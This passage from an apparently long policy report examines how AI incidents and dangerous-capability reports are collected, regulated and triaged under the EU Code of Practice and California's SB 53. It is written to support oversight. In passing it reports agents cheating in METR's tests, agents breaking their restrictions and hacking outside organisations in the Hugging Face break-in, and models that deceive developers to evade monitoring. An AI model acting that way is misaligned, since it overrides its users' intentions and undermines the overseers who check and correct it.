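METR collects a narrower kind of incident, in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The June 2026 version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 entries. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from a user's post, although the search of X had found hundreds of incidents.

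The difference between 21 incidents for Anthropic and three for OpenAI could mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often, or that Anthropic publishes more about what they do. Thirteen of the 21 involved Claude Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use, so heavy public use cannot explain the number. The model may have behaved worse than others, but Anthropic had also studied it closely and described individual incidents in enough detail for METR to include them.

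An invented example shows how large the effect of openness can be.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 100 million | 100 million |
| Serious incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents the developer detects | 8 | 10 |
| Incidents the developer publishes | 8 | 1 |

A catalogue of public documents would list eight incidents for developer A and one for developer B, although B's agents misbehaved four times as often. If customers or regulators used the catalogue to rank the two, A could improve its ranking by monitoring less or publishing less.

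The total also depends on which cases METR chose to include. Its tests produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it included those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. METR reports that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents because no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. But an agent that successfully hid its actions would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported far more severe incidents.

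More consistent disclosure would reduce this problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

### Counts without a denominator

Aviation's safety record is convincing because analysts know how much people fly. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No comparable figure exists for total AI use, so a rising number of incidents does not show that AI has become more dangerous.

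Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, at least 3.6 times as many. If people used AI ten times as much in 2025 as in 2022, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by more than half. Atherton also told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention.

The editors' interests also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, more than the 11 about agents and cybersecurity. Reports of manipulated videos during Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local coverage for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

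The OECD charts AI incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. It notes that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. But the share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits, even if AI use became no safer.

Companies are also hard to compare because the developer of the AI tool is often unknown. Booth reports that this was true of more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a scam spreads on Facebook, for instance, articles name Meta but often do not identify the tool that made the fake video. A company that owns a popular platform can therefore appear in many entries, even when the developer of the tool is never listed.

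### Definitions, precedents and records

The databases have helped governments and researchers agree on terms. McGregor says the AI Incident Database helped lay some of the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, and that this work led to efforts on formal standards at ETSI and ISO. With shared definitions, a regulator can tell whether two organisations that each report 50 incidents have counted the same kind of event.

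Old entries also provide precedents. Editors can mark an event as a "variant" if it involves the same system as an earlier incident and has similar causes and harm. A developer that receives a complaint about an agent deleting emails can look up the OpenClaw case and see whether the cause was the same. A regulator can check whether a problem has returned after a company reported fixing it.

The AI Incident Database preserves the full text of its sources, including local reports that might otherwise disappear. Researchers can use these reports to study questions that the original editors did not consider. *From Incidents to Insights*, for example, examined how companies, governments and others had responded to harm. Researchers could also search forums for posts that described the technique used in each confirmed cyberattack in the database before the attack happened. This would give a rough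 estimate of how often users had described a dangerous capability before an attacker used it.

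## Reporting channels in law, company practice and research proposals

Database editors can record only what somebody has published. Lawmakers can require developers to look for reports, or they can set up an office that takes reports from the public. The EU has mainly done the first, while California has created a public portal for serious incidents. The programmer with the file server exploit found a capability but harmed nobody, so that finding fits the EU's rules better than California's. However, the EU has no official form for ordinary users to report such a finding.

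### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly, a risk of large-scale harm). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a company can meet those duties. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every company following it must assess. One is cyber offence, which includes automatically finding software flaws and writing exploits.

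Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after release. Companies must gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities and effects, and about its "affordances", such as the tools it can use. The measure gives 11 examples of how to do this, and several would bring in user reports:

- collecting feedback from users
- offering reporting channels, which can be anonymous, and incident forms
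- paying bug bounties
- monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use

Companies must take these examples into account but don't have to use any particular one. A developer could consider searching forums, decide that its usage logs are more informative, and still comply. The Code sets a firmer duty to look for reports of serious incidents than for reports of dangerous capabilities. Measure 9.1 commits companies to reviewing sources such as police reports, news stories, social media posts and incident databases for information about serious incidents. Companies must also tell users about any direct channels for reporting such incidents to the company or the authorities.

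Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for companies to send an initial report to the EU's AI Office once they learn, or have good reason to suspect, that their model was involved in a serious incident.

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
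| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a company on 1 March, and the developer discovers its model's role on 20 March. The initial report is due by 25 March. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Because the first deadline depends on when the developer becomes aware of the incident, a developer that monitors poorly will have a later deadline. The duty to review outside sources partly offsets this incentive not to look for incidents.

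The reports must identify the model, describe the chain of events and eventually explain the root cause, including the inputs people gave the model and any safeguards that failed. Samwald and colleagues warn that this information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company hears of an incident. They therefore want companies to record it in advance, which would also make capability reports easier to check.

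### When a capability report reopens a risk assessment

Before releasing a model, a company that follows the Code must write a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The company must then also repeat its full risk assessment.

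The measure's examples of such grounds match the reasons why tests before release can miss a capability. They include new tools, more computing power at run time and changes in how people build the model into other software. They also include serious incidents and near misses, even those involving a similar model from another company, and any development suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. This last example matters because the programmer's post may reveal an ability the model had all along, rather than a change in the model.

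Whether the company must reopen its assessment because of the post depends on what it argued in its Model Report. If it wrote that its model could not produce working exploits for well-maintained servers, a confirmed exploit would undermine that argument. If it assumed that the model could do this and relied on filters to stop attackers, the post would change little unless the filters had also failed.

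A company must complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time", with no fixed number of days. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and give the AI Office each update within five business days of approving it. The AI Office might therefore hear of a break-in within five days but wait months to learn of an ability that nobody has yet misused. Even then, it would receive the company's revised assessment, but not necessarily the user's report.

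### Who signed the Code, and how the EU enforces it

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must show this another way. The Commission's list of signatories in April 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here.

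Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. All three have released open-weight models, for which forum posts are especially valuable, but none has promised to follow the Code's methods for finding such posts.

The AI Office has been able to penalise companies for breaking these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The office says it will still try technical discussions with companies first. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

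Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

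Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported an incident even though the law may not have required it. This disagreement concerns actual break-ins and does not settle whether a company would violate the Act by ignoring a credible forum post about a new ability.

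### Three EU forms that an ordinary user can't use

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three reporting tools that the AI Office has launched. None of them suits the programmer.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets anyone report a suspected violation by an AI system that the AI Office supervises. But it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. It also requires the person's name and contact details.

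A second channel does accept complaints about those articles, but only from businesses that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. The programmer could use it if they sold a product that used the model. However, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the business to explain which rule the model's maker broke, and a model can have a dangerous ability even if its maker broke no rule.

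The third tool allows anonymous reports from whistleblowers with a professional connection to an AI company. Users without such a connection could not use it, but an employee could use it to report that the company had ignored a user's warning.

The EU therefore relies on the developer to receive capability reports and decide what they mean. This is practical in some ways, since the developer may be the only one with the session record. But the regulator has no independent way to find out how many credible reports a company has dismissed.

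### California's portal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives the public a more direct way to report. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident", according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

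Counsel Stack reproduces the section of the law that lists what the reporting form must include:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

The list does not include the model's version, the prompts or a record of the session, although the office could ask for more. A user would also have trouble with the second item, which requires knowing the legal definition.

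The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. A public report that the office has not reviewed would therefore not be counted in the summary.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature and the governor may see them, possibly with sensitive information redacted, according to CalMatters (2025).

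Confidentiality may encourage reports from people who would never post in public, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that several people have reported the same thing.

No count of the reports the portal has received has been published yet. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. The first yearly summary may include a count, but a low number would be hard to interpret because the law defines "incident" so narrowly.

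### A break-in that did not qualify

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the first three:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

For the second kind, a catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

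Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth kind could apply, and they found each of its conditions uncertain. The agents had broken their restrictions, but they might have been using every available means to solve the task rather than deceiving anyone. The second condition was probably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused only limited damage.

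California officials reached a firmer conclusion. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the state legislature that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An exploit on a programmer's spare laptop would certainly not meet it either, since this attack involved hundreds of agents and a real victim.

The differences between the two sets of rules become clearer if we apply them to the three versions of the file server case.

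| Case | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer tries the exploit on a spare laptop and posts about it | Capability information; may reopen the risk assessment | Does not qualify |
| The agent attacks a live server by mistake, but a firewall blocks it | Near miss; may reopen the risk assessment | Does not qualify unless the fourth kind applies |
| A criminal uses the exploit to lock a hospital's records | Serious incident; initial report due in 2 or 5 days, depending on the disruption | Probably does not qualify unless the harm is catastrophic |

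A single hospital attack (third row) could be serious enough to fall under the EU's shortest reporting deadline but still fall below California's threshold, since a criminal's deliberate use of a model is not obviously a loss of control.

Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers should base reporting on whether information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk. They suggest including unexpected information, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. They object to the present definition partly because a developer may not know whether an event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated, yet the law makes those conclusions a condition for reporting.

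The proposal could cover the programmer's exploit. But if every claim on a forum qualified, it could also produce far more reports than a state office could read. One solution is to require developers to report only capabilities they have confirmed and not already disclosed. The initial report could be as short as the one SB 53 requires now, with more detail if the state asks for it.

The law may change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices that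 will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so they have the same gap. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't help with capabilities that developers don't have to report.

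Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, a requirement that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a US state. If auditors examine how a company handles warnings from users, they might find credible reports of dangerous capabilities that the company never passed on.

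### What companies accept

Neither the EU nor the states offer a suitable form, so a user who finds a dangerous capability will usually have to tell the developer. Most companies' reporting channels, however, are designed for other purposes.

Feedback buttons in chatbots and coding agents collect opinions about individual answers. They can be valuable because the user can submit the conversation along with the complaint. But a programmer who has obtained a working exploit has nothing to complain about, and if they click the thumbs-up button, the developer may record it as ordinary positive feedback.

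Security bounties mostly reward people for finding flaws in a company's own systems. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers because they were not individual bugs that it could fix directly. It asked people to report those problems on a separate form. Google made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it launched a reward programme for its AI products and directed reports of jailbreaks and harmful content to the products' feedback tools.

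Jailbreak bounties come closer to testing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has run one, offering $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak that would make its model answer ten biological safety questions. These programmes pay people to defeat a safeguard, which the programmer may not have done, so they pay nothing for the most important part of the finding, that the model is better at this than the developer thought.

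A developer could close this gap by adding "the model can do something it couldn't do in your published tests" to its reporting form. Attracting bug hunters would be harder, because a company would have to pay them more than they expect to earn by keeping a successful technique to themselves, without rewarding exaggerated claims.

Companies also choose how much to reveal about what they learn. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside investigators examine its records only for 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. A company can therefore publish an accurate account of an incident without saying whether it ignored earlier warnings, which is what someone assessing a reporting channel would most want to know.

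### Four research proposals

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify seven dimensions on which such systems differ. Applying these dimensions to the EU Code and SB 53 shows where each would accept or exclude a user's report of a dangerous capability.

| Dimension | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Keep systemic risks acceptable | Give the government more evidence about risks |
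| Who reports to whom | Users to developers; developers to the AI Office | Developers and the public to the state |
| Type of incident | Serious incidents, with near misses and capabilities used in risk assessments | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| How far the risk has materialised | Mainly actual harm for incident reports; no harm needed to reopen an assessment | Actual harm for three of the four kinds |
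| Enforcement | Voluntary Code, backed by a binding law | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity | Suggests anonymous channels | Confidential; the required contents do not include a name |
| Action after a report | Developer investigates and may revise its assessment | State must review developers' reports and may review the public's |

Early warning depends most on how far a risk must have materialised before a reporting channel covers it, but it also depends on who reports to whom. California accepts reports directly from the public but excludes most capability findings. The EU Code covers capabilities, but it leaves the developer in charge of handling users' reports.

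The other three proposals differ in how they treat harm. Gailmard and colleagues propose an adverse-event reporting system for AI, similar to those in medicine and other fields. Such a system could reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, and reports from many companies would help a regulator see problems that no single developer could. But people usually report an adverse event only after it has happened to someone. The system would cover the programmer's exploit only if it also accepted reports of hazards.

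Aggregated individual reporting collects people's accounts of problems with one AI system and combines them over time. It works well for problems that a single case wouldn't reveal. For example, if a medical chatbot gives slightly worse advice to older patients, no patient may notice, but hundreds of accounts could reveal the pattern. Dangerous capabilities need almost the opposite approach, because one detailed report can be enough to establish that a capability exists.

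*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) comes closest to what the programmer needs, because it covers flaws whether or not they have harmed anyone. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of findings, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. It also calls for companies to promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. Such a promise would matter to someone who deliberately tests whether a model can write exploits, since the company might otherwise treat the test as a violation of its terms of use.

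The EU Code already offers a limited version of this protection. Companies that follow it must not retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or using their findings to threaten anyone. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But the Code describes evaluators whom companies select using published criteria, so a programmer who discovers an ability by accident would probably not qualify.

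Even under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, a developer could reject a report of the file server exploit on the grounds that it describes no flaw. A model that writes an exploit for its user's own server has arguably worked as intended. The standard form would need a separate category for capabilities that the developer underestimated.

Their idea of passing reports to several companies would be especially useful for that category. If one model can write exploits for file servers, competing models with similar test scores may be able to as well, and their developers could check within days. The file server's maintainers should also be told about the flaw and given the exploit, which they need to fix it. Rival developers could start with a description of the task and the agent software, which would spread less information that an attacker could use.

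## How a developer or regulator could sort the reports

The developer might receive the programmer's post about the file server along with 9,999 other reports, and someone would have to decide which to read closely, which to test and which to act on. Drug regulators, security teams and AI testers already have methods for parts of this work, and a developer could combine them into one eight-step procedure.

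| Step | Existing practice | What the combination adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Drug companies document in advance which sources they will search | Searching for delighted posts as well as alarmed ones |
| Check minimum content | Drug regulators and AI flaw forms ask for certain details | Asking what the human contributed and how many runs failed |
| Merge duplicates | Drug-safety staff merge reports of the same case | Keeping a count of independent finders |
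| Score plausibility and severity | Security teams rank software flaws | Ranking a model's abilities |
| Reproduce | Software maintainers check that a flaw is real | Making the model find the flaw again without hints |
| Compare | Researchers run trials with and without a model | A quick check against an older model and ordinary tools |
| Run a full evaluation | Developers test models before release | Building the test around what the user did |
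| Decide | Security teams use decision tables | Four outcomes for capability reports: close, watch, test or escalate |

Nobody has tried the whole procedure on real reports, and the details of the file server case below are invented.

### From a forum post to a testable claim

The developer's staff search a fixed list of forums every day and receive reports through feedback buttons, the security inbox and the bounty programme. On 3 March they find the programmer's post, which has a screenshot and the claim that "the new model" broke into a file server.

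A reviewer checks whether the post gives the model and version, the agent software and tools, the prompts, the output and the human's contribution. Many reporting forms would not have collected all this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The researchers' own form has six required fields and shows optional ones only when they are relevant.

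The reviewer writes to the programmer, who sends the full session record. The record shows which version and agent software the programmer used. It also shows that the programmer told the agent to start with the login code, and that two earlier sessions had found nothing.

Until the programmer replies, the reviewer must decide how much to trust the post. CERT/CC's *Report Credibility*, guidance from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it. The aim is to avoid rejecting real reports, even if analysts waste some time on false ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to do the opposite, which suits a study of trends better than a warning system. Presuming credibility wastes more time when people can produce false reports with AI in minutes,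 as the curl team found in 2025.

### Merging copies and setting priorities

By 5 March the developer has six reports about the file server. Four people have reposted the programmer's screenshot, and a student in another country has described the same flaw. The student's session took place on 27 February, before the programmer's post, and used different prompts. The reviewer merges all six reports into one case but records two independent finders.

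The reviewer then scores plausibility and severity separately. In its list of credibility indicators, CERT/CC advises more scepticism the more extreme the claimed impact, but notes that a flaw can be real even if the reporter exaggerates its impact. The programmer's claim that the model "can hack anything" is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the narrower claim that it wrote this exploit.

To judge severity, the reviewer can borrow from schemes that rank software flaws. CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, asks five questions: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how important the affected systems are, and how much the public could suffer. The answers place the flaw in one of four categories: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

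A newer CISA scheme reduces this to four questions with two answers each, and sets a deadline for every combination of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reproduces the full table. Agencies can leave the least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade, but must fix the most urgent within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. A flaw that CISA does not list as exploited still gets the three-day deadline if the system is open to the internet, attackers can automate the attack, and a successful attack gives them total control. Setting urgent deadlines without waiting for known exploitation suits capability reports, because they are most useful before anyone has come to harm.

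The file server exploit meets all three conditions, so the reviewer asks for a test within three days, without waiting to see whether the model attracts a disproportionate share of such reports. Fixing the file server will not close the case, since the model may find similar flaws in other programs.

### Reproducing the result

The developer's security team runs the exploit on an isolated copy of the file server, and it works. CERT/CC says a screenshot or code snippet is enough to validate some simple reports, while others require virtual machines, a test network and debuggers. The team also finds the programmer's session in the developer's logs, which rules out a forged transcript.

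This shows that the flaw is real and that the model found it once. To measure the ability, the team runs the model with the same agent software 100 times with the programmer's hint and 100 times without it. The team also runs an older model 100 times without the hint.

| Test | Runs that produced a working exploit |
|---|---|
| Current model, told to start with the login code | 22 of 100 |
| Current model, no hint | 6 of 100 |
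| Older model, no hint | 0 of 100 |

The programmer's hint clearly helped, but the model can succeed without it. With six successes in 100 runs, the true rate is probably between roughly 3% and 12%. Even at 6%, a working exploit costs about $83 on average if each run costs $5, and an attacker with a private copy of the server can discard the failures automatically.

The comparison with the older model is less certain. If the two models were equally good, a gap as large as six to zero would arise about 3% of the time, and the older model's true success rate could be as high as 3%. Only a few hundred more runs would be needed to settle the question. If the older model had done as well as the new one, the developer would have underrated both.

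The team also asks a security engineer who has not seen the exploit to look for the flaw with ordinary bug-finding software. After two days, the engineer has made the server crash but has no exploit. This is enough to show that the model may add something beyond ordinary software and to justify a full evaluation, though a test with one engineer can't replace a controlled trial.

The full evaluation tests whether the ability extends beyond one server. The team chooses 30 programs with flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and tries several kinds of agent software with large token budgets. The model writes working exploits for five of the programs, and the older model does so for one. The developer's filters block none of the five, because each request looks like ordinary debugging. The developer had told the public that the model could not do this without expert help.

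### Close, watch, test or escalate

A reviewer can use the same decision table each time new evidence arrives.

| What the reviewer knows | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is fake, or the claim would be harmless even if true | Close | Record the reason |
| The claim would be severe, but nobody can supply enough detail to test it | Watch | Name a person to review it in 30 days and after any similar report |
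| The claim would be severe and is detailed enough to test | Test | Try to reproduce it within three days |
| 100 runs fail to reproduce it | Watch | Try again when better agent software appears |
| Staff reproduce it, but ordinary tools do as well or the developer has already disclosed the ability | Close | Still report any software flaw to its maintainers |
| Staff reproduce it, and ordinary tools do clearly worse | Test | Run the full evaluation, with temporary limits if necessary |
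| The full evaluation confirms a severe ability that the developer had underrated | Escalate | Senior staff choose restrictions and inform the authorities |
| Attackers are already using the ability | Escalate | Act before the tests are complete |

The programmer's post starts at "watch", moves to "test" when the session record arrives, and ends at "escalate". The 30-day and three-day limits are suggestions, and a shorter legal deadline would override them.

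The table has no minimum number of reports, by design. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 for AI systems that escape human control. Isolated incidents in real use reach level 2, and consistent patterns across several deployments reach level 3. Counting incidents makes sense for propensity, because a single strange session may be a fluke. But a developer that waited for a pattern of exploits before testing the first one would lose the benefit of an early warning.

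Once a case is escalated, the developer can use any of the five responses listed in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023): restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, prohibiting some uses, and shutting it down. In the paper's invented example, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes agents much more useful, including to people running a campaign against a small country's government. The company then restores the limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

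In the file server case, a usage limit would do little, because one success takes only about 17 runs on average. Shutting the model down would also take it away from people who use it to fix flaws. The developer could instead restrict exploit writing to customers whose identity and work it has checked. This would still inconvenience some defenders, as happened to Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyse its attacker's commands.

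None of these restrictions works on an open-weight model that people run on their own machines. Its developer can only warn the maintainers of vulnerable software and reconsider what it releases next.

### Most reports that pass the first screen are false

The file server case had a cooperative reporter and a session record. Most reports will have neither, and even an accurate screen will pass many false ones. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 reports describe a real dangerous capability. A first screen of content and scoring passes 90% of the real reports and 2% of the false ones. A second check, a quick attempt by staff to reproduce the result, passes 90% of the real reports that reach it and 5% of the false ones.

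| Stage | Real | False | Total | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| After the first screen | 18 | 200 | 218 | 8% |
| After the second check | 16 | 10 | 26 | 62% |

The first screen rejects 98% of the false reports, but 11 of every 12 reports that pass it are still false because false reports were so common at the start. If only two of the 10,000 reports were real, fewer than 1% of those left after the first screen would be real, and about 14% of those left after the second check. A report that has passed only the first screen isn't enough reason for a developer to restrict its model. Most of the reports its staff receive from the first screen will be false, but that doesn't mean the screen is useless.

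The work is manageable if the developer does it in stages. Suppose the first screen takes two minutes per report, the second check four hours and a full evaluation 40 hours. The three stages would then take about 330, 870 and 1,050 hours. One or two people could do the work if the reports arrive over a year, but the developer would need about 14 people if they arrive in a month, perhaps after a famous incident. Without the first screen, the second check alone would take 40,000 hours.

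The procedure misses about four of the 20 real reports, two at each stage. The developer could loosen the first screen to catch 95% of real reports, but if the screen then wrongly passed 5% of the others, the developer would have 300 more reports to examine in the second check. Finding one more real report would take about 1,200 hours of extra work. That could be well worth the time if the report described a working attack on hospital equipment, but not if it described a slightly better phishing email.

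These figures also depend on the two checks failing for different reasons. If both rely on the same language model's reading of a transcript, a forgery that passes the first is likely to pass the second. Running the exploit is a much better second check because it tests whether the code works, however convincing the transcript is.

A developer can measure how many real reports its screen catches by planting reports that it knows are real, such as reworded versions of old confirmed cases. If the screen catches 45 of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. Rereading a random sample of rejected reports is less efficient. The first screen rejects about 9,780 reports, two of them real, so a sample of 500 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the real ones.

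### How vehicle-defect screening failed

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sorts drivers' complaints in a similar way. The agency's failures are well documented from the case of a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. The switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. Investigators linked the fault to more than 110 deaths.

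The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined why NHTSA had missed the fault. The agency had received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models since 2003. Many probably concerned other faults, but some described this one exactly. In September 2003, for example, a driver reported that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches.

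One employee did the first screening of all complaints, about 330 a day in 2014. The employee judged each in seconds, partly because other duties took up half the day, and passed about 10% to eight specialists. In the last year or so before the GM recall, the specialists received only 27 of the 926 complaints about the recalled cars, or 3%. Eleven of the 27 mentioned front air bags that had not opened, but the specialists dismissed them with notes such as "minimal hazard".

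The specialists could not recognise the pattern because they did not know when the air bags were supposed to open. Three of those who handled air bags had no training in them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving exploit reports to customer-support staff who cannot tell a harmless software crash from one that lets an attacker take over a machine.

In a February 2007 report on a fatal crash, a Wisconsin state trooper cited five complaints on NHTSA's website about switches turning off, and suggested that this had stopped the air bags from opening. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report that year, but neither noted the link. The trooper found a usable signal in the complaints while trying to explain one crash, which is a good reason to search old reports again whenever a new case suggests what to look for.

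In November 2007 an agency panel decided against an investigation and recorded no reason. It asked for the problem to be monitored, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. When another employee reconsidered the case in 2010, the rate of complaints was falling, so the agency dropped it again. The decision table therefore requires a recorded reason for closing a case and a named person responsible for each case being watched. A fall in the number of reports should not be a reason to close a case, because people may simply have stopped complaining.

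NHTSA also preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% did in 2011 and 2012. The agency achieved this high rate partly by declining uncertain cases. Employees learned not to propose problems like those that managers had rejected before, and one described resubmitting a proposal as "beating a dead horse". An AI developer whose full evaluations nearly always confirm the report should suspect that its earlier checks are too strict.

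NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 to 88 employees between 2016 and 2021 but opened about as many investigations of the main types as before, according to the follow-up audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). The auditors sampled 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their deadlines. Preliminary evaluations had a target of 120 days but took 617 on average. Priority scores were missing from 41% of the office's records, including some about fires and fuel leaks, and a scoring scheme is of little use if reviewers skip it when they are busy.

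The auditors knew which complaints mattered because they were looking back after a disaster. NHTSA's staff did not have that hindsight, but the lack of training, missing reasons and abandoned monitoring would have been faults even without it.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Planted reports measure how many real reports a screen rejects, but they reveal nothing about cases that never reached the developer. The formula that estimates how many flaws remain in a program can help here too. Suppose a forum search finds 40 real cases and the developer's reporting form finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The estimated total is

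40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The form received 12 of the forum's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also received 30% of all cases, its 30 cases come from a total of about 100. The two channels together received 58 different cases, so about 42 reached neither.

With numbers this small the estimate is rough. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give a version that corrects a bias in small samples:

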